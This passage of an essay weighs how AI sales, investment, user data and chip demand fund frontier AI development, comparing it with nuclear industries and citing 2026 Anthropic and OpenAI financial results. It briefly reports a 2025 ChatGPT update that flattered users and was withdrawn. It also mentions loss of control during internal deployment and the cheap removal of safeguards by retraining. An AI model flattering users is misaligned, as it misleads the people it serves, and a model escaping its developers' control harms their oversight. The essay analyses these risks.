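The usual reply is that governments have enough other reasons to build nuclear power stations, such as cutting carbon emissions and replacing old plants. Skills also pass from the military to the civilian industry, since the US Navy trains its own reactor operators and many later work in power stations. Britain opened no new nuclear power station after 1995 but went on building submarines. The submarines were years late, partly because experienced designers had left, but a long gap in submarine orders explains their departure better than the lack of new power stations does.

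Since 2023 the British government has openly planned civilian and military nuclear skills together, so the remaining dispute is over how much the civilian industry subsidises the military. Stirling and Johnstone's case for a subsidy is fairly good for submarine reactors but much weaker for warheads. Israel and North Korea have built arsenals without any nuclear power stations, and no nuclear-armed state appears to need the civilian industry's money to stay armed.

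### What AI sales paid for in the third quarter of 2026

There is strong evidence that sales pay for AI developers' computing and staff. Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it listed its shares in November 2026, and journalists have seen OpenAI's results. The Anthropic figures below come from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, and the OpenAI figures come from Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

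| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.567 billion | $10.9 billion (adjusted) |
| Operating costs (revenue plus loss) | $17.5 billion | $20.9 billion (adjusted) |
| Share of operating costs that sales covered | 97% | 48% |

The two percentages are not fully comparable. OpenAI's adjusted loss leaves out 2.6 billion dollars of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report on the results. With that pay included, sales covered about 43 per cent of OpenAI's costs. Anthropic's loss already includes share-based pay, as well as two billion dollars of charges for matching employees' donations. Without those items, Anthropic made an adjusted profit of 15 per cent of revenue, so sales covered about 118 per cent of its remaining costs.

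The companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. Including the partner's share adds to both revenue and costs, which pushes the percentage towards 100.

Neither percentage measures how much of the research customers paid for. Dividing revenue by total costs can make research look more dependent on sales than it is, because the total includes the cost of answering customers' requests, which a company without customers would not have. If OpenAI had spent six billion dollars on serving customers (an invented figure), its ten billion of revenue would have left four billion, enough to cover about 27 per cent of its other 14.9 billion in costs.

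These sales also don't require AI to have spread through the whole economy, because heavy use by some thousands of companies can pay for a frontier developer while most schools, hospitals and small firms hardly use AI. Most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, with a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). By September, about 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year. Anthropic reported that existing customers had increased their spending about ninefold in a year, while its total revenue rose about twelvefold. If the ninefold figure covers all customers, roughly three quarters of its revenue came from customers who were already buying a year earlier.

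### What investors pay for

Investors cover most of the gap between OpenAI's sales and its costs. Its adjusted loss was nearly $120 million a day in the third quarter, although an operating loss is not the same as cash spent. OpenAI's position was worse in 2025, with revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Nearly half of those costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing power. OpenAI is now raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

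Anthropic needs investors mainly for expansion. It raised 65 billion dollars in May 2026, and its sale of shares in November raised 81.3 billion, a record for a stock market listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It has promised to spend about 895 billion dollars over the next two decades, mostly on computing, which is around 13 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate.

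There is good evidence that expected sales attract this money, since investors normally want a profit and growing revenue makes one more likely. It is harder to tell how much they are paying for present products rather than future abilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as a plan to build AI that improves itself, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. On that reading, investors are directly funding one of the abilities that most worry safety researchers, before any customer can buy it.

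Some investors fund AI companies that have no sales. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about three billion dollars by 2025 without selling a product. But that is less than a twentieth of what Anthropic raised in May 2026 alone. Investors will apparently fund a research company because they believe in future AI, though there is little evidence that they would fund the largest developers if nobody were buying.

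### What users' data adds

People who use a model also produce material for training the next one. In 2022 OpenAI took requests that users had sent to its models, hired people to write and rank answers, and used this data to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Testers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the older GPT-3, even when InstructGPT was less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size.

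User feedback can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI gave more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when it updated one of ChatGPT's models. The new version flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

The link through customer data is weaker than the financial ones. OpenAI and Anthropic said in 2025 that by default they did not train on business customers' data, and business customers now provide more than half of OpenAI's revenue. Many of the customers who pay most may therefore contribute little data. Developers can also train models without any customers, on programming and mathematics problems that a computer can check. Wide use probably helps developers make models pleasant and practical, but there is much less evidence that it gives models dangerous abilities they would otherwise lack.

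### How demand for chips pays for better chips

Commercial demand for chips can help AI research before anyone sells AI. In 2012, researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, the image-recognition program that helped start the present AI boom, on two Nvidia graphics cards made for video games. Gamers had paid for the development of that hardware.

AI has since become Nvidia's main business. In the year to January 2025, the company spent $12.9 billion on research and development, about a tenth of its revenue. The evidence for this link is strong over several years, because with fewer sales Nvidia would have less to spend on new designs and its suppliers would have less reason to build factories.

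Over a few months, a drop in AI sales could instead speed up frontier development, because developers could rent chips more cheaply or use their own for more experiments. Demand for computing power currently exceeds supply, which is why Anthropic pays much more for it on short contracts than on long ones.

### Whether the product and the danger are the same thing

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that enrichment and reprocessing mark a fairly clear boundary between civilian and military nuclear programmes, but that no such boundary separates peaceful AI models from harmful ones. A system that helps chemists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

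They exaggerate how clear the line is between civilian and military nuclear technology, since the civilian industry also enriches uranium and reprocesses spent fuel. Their argument about AI is stronger. Buying electricity from a reactor in Bangladesh does not make anyone's warheads more powerful, but a company that pays for an AI model to write software is paying for a skill that can also be used to find security flaws or speed up research on the next model.

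Developers can still offer customers less than their models can do. They can block requests about biological weapons, watch for suspicious accounts, or sell a weaker model than the one they use themselves. These measures can reduce misuse by customers, but the developer's own copy keeps its abilities, so they do little about loss of control during internal deployment or a seizure of power by the people in charge. Klyman and Piliero also note that anyone who can retrain a model on harmful data can remove its safeguards cheaply.

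A customer who buys a narrow product, such as a program that reads X-rays, may contribute very little to any of these dangers. The link between adoption and risk is strongest for general models that can program, run experiments and act on their own, and these are the models the leading developers are trying hardest to sell.

### What would happen if adoption stalled

If sales stopped growing but did not fall, Anthropic could carry on at roughly its present size, while OpenAI would have to find about 11 billion dollars a quarter or cut its costs. A complete collapse in sales would be much harder to survive but would not stop work at once. Anthropic had 146.6 billion dollars in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That would cover costs at the third-quarter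 rate for about two years (146.6 ÷ 17.5 ≈ 8.4 quarters), even before counting its share sale.

That calculation is rough, because lenders might withdraw the credit and Anthropic has promised to spend more in later years. In October Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted 630 billion dollars of Anthropic's computing deals and found that the company could not cancel 70 per cent of that amount. Paying for that computing would drain the company's money, but in the meantime Anthropic would have many computers that customers were not using, and its researchers could use them to train and test new models.

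Google depends less on AI sales than either company. Its parent, Alphabet, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, mostly from advertising. A stall could therefore leave frontier AI with even fewer developers, probably those with another profitable business or government backing.

The United States could afford to support a frontier AI developer. At their third-quarter rate, Anthropic's costs would be about 70 billion dollars a year, almost the same as the 69.2 billion that ICAN estimates the American government spent on nuclear weapons in 2025. It is less clear whether Congress would vote for this. In 2023, according to Klyman and Piliero, companies built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two.

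There are precedents for both answers. In the early 1960s, American missile and space programmes bought most of the first integrated circuits, before these had much of a commercial market. Shaw and colleagues note that governments also paid for supercomputers far more powerful than any in private hands during the Cold War. But the British and American governments cut their funding for AI research in the 1970s after disappointing results.

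The effect of a stall in adoption would depend on its cause. If companies stopped buying AI because the models had stopped improving, governments would have less reason to pay for new models and less to fear from them. If companies held back because of regulation, public distrust or the trouble of reorganising their work, the models might still be improving. A government that feared a rival's AI could then have a strong motive to replace the lost revenue, much as governments paid for nuclear bombs that had no commercial use.

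Less money would buy less computing power, but developers are also learning to train models with less of it. Ho and colleagues estimated that training efficiency improves sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of today's computing power could match today's models in about 15 months. It would probably take longer, because researchers need computing power to find better methods.

Commercial adoption therefore seems to have a large effect on how fast frontier AI advances and how many companies can afford to develop it, but less effect on whether anyone develops it at all. How much a drop in adoption would slow progress is very uncertain, because no frontier developer has yet lost most of its customers.

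### Whether customers make developers more careful

Selling AI could also reduce some risks. Businesses do not want models that delete their files or leak their secrets, so developers earn money by making models follow instructions. Users also find faults, as they did with ChatGPT's flattery. In contrast, secrecy hid many nuclear accidents even from the engineers responsible for the weapons' safety.

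Customers are much less likely to notice a danger that stays inside the company, or to pay extra to prevent a rare disaster that would mostly harm other people. Competition can also encourage developers to spend less on safety or release models sooner. Competition is already pushing prices down, and Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

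Selling abroad also gives foreign regulators, such as the European Union, some power over American developers. Financial regulation has led developers to disclose information about safety, including Anthropic's November warning to shareholders about its acceleration threshold. A secret government project would have no shareholders, so it would not have to make disclosures of this kind.

Pressure from shareholders could still work against caution. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two protections. The company is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Its founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters, so outside investors cannot easily force them to hurry. Mowshowitz concluded in October that Anthropic would not slow down much unless its rivals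 did too. Yet the company announced its six-week training delay only 11 days after its shares began trading. This is evidence that a listed company can accept some delay on its own, though six weeks is a small sacrifice for a company with so much money.

The threat of lawsuits works best for harms a company could afford to pay for. An AI catastrophe that killed millions of people would cost far more than any developer is worth, so the threat of damages would deter developers less than the size of the harm suggests. Civilian nuclear power had a similar problem. In 1957 American insurers would not fully cover reactor accidents, and Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the industry has to pay, now to roughly 16 billion dollars. Congress thought it needed the law to get companies to build nuclear power stations, and AI developers could make the same argument for a limit of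 their own.
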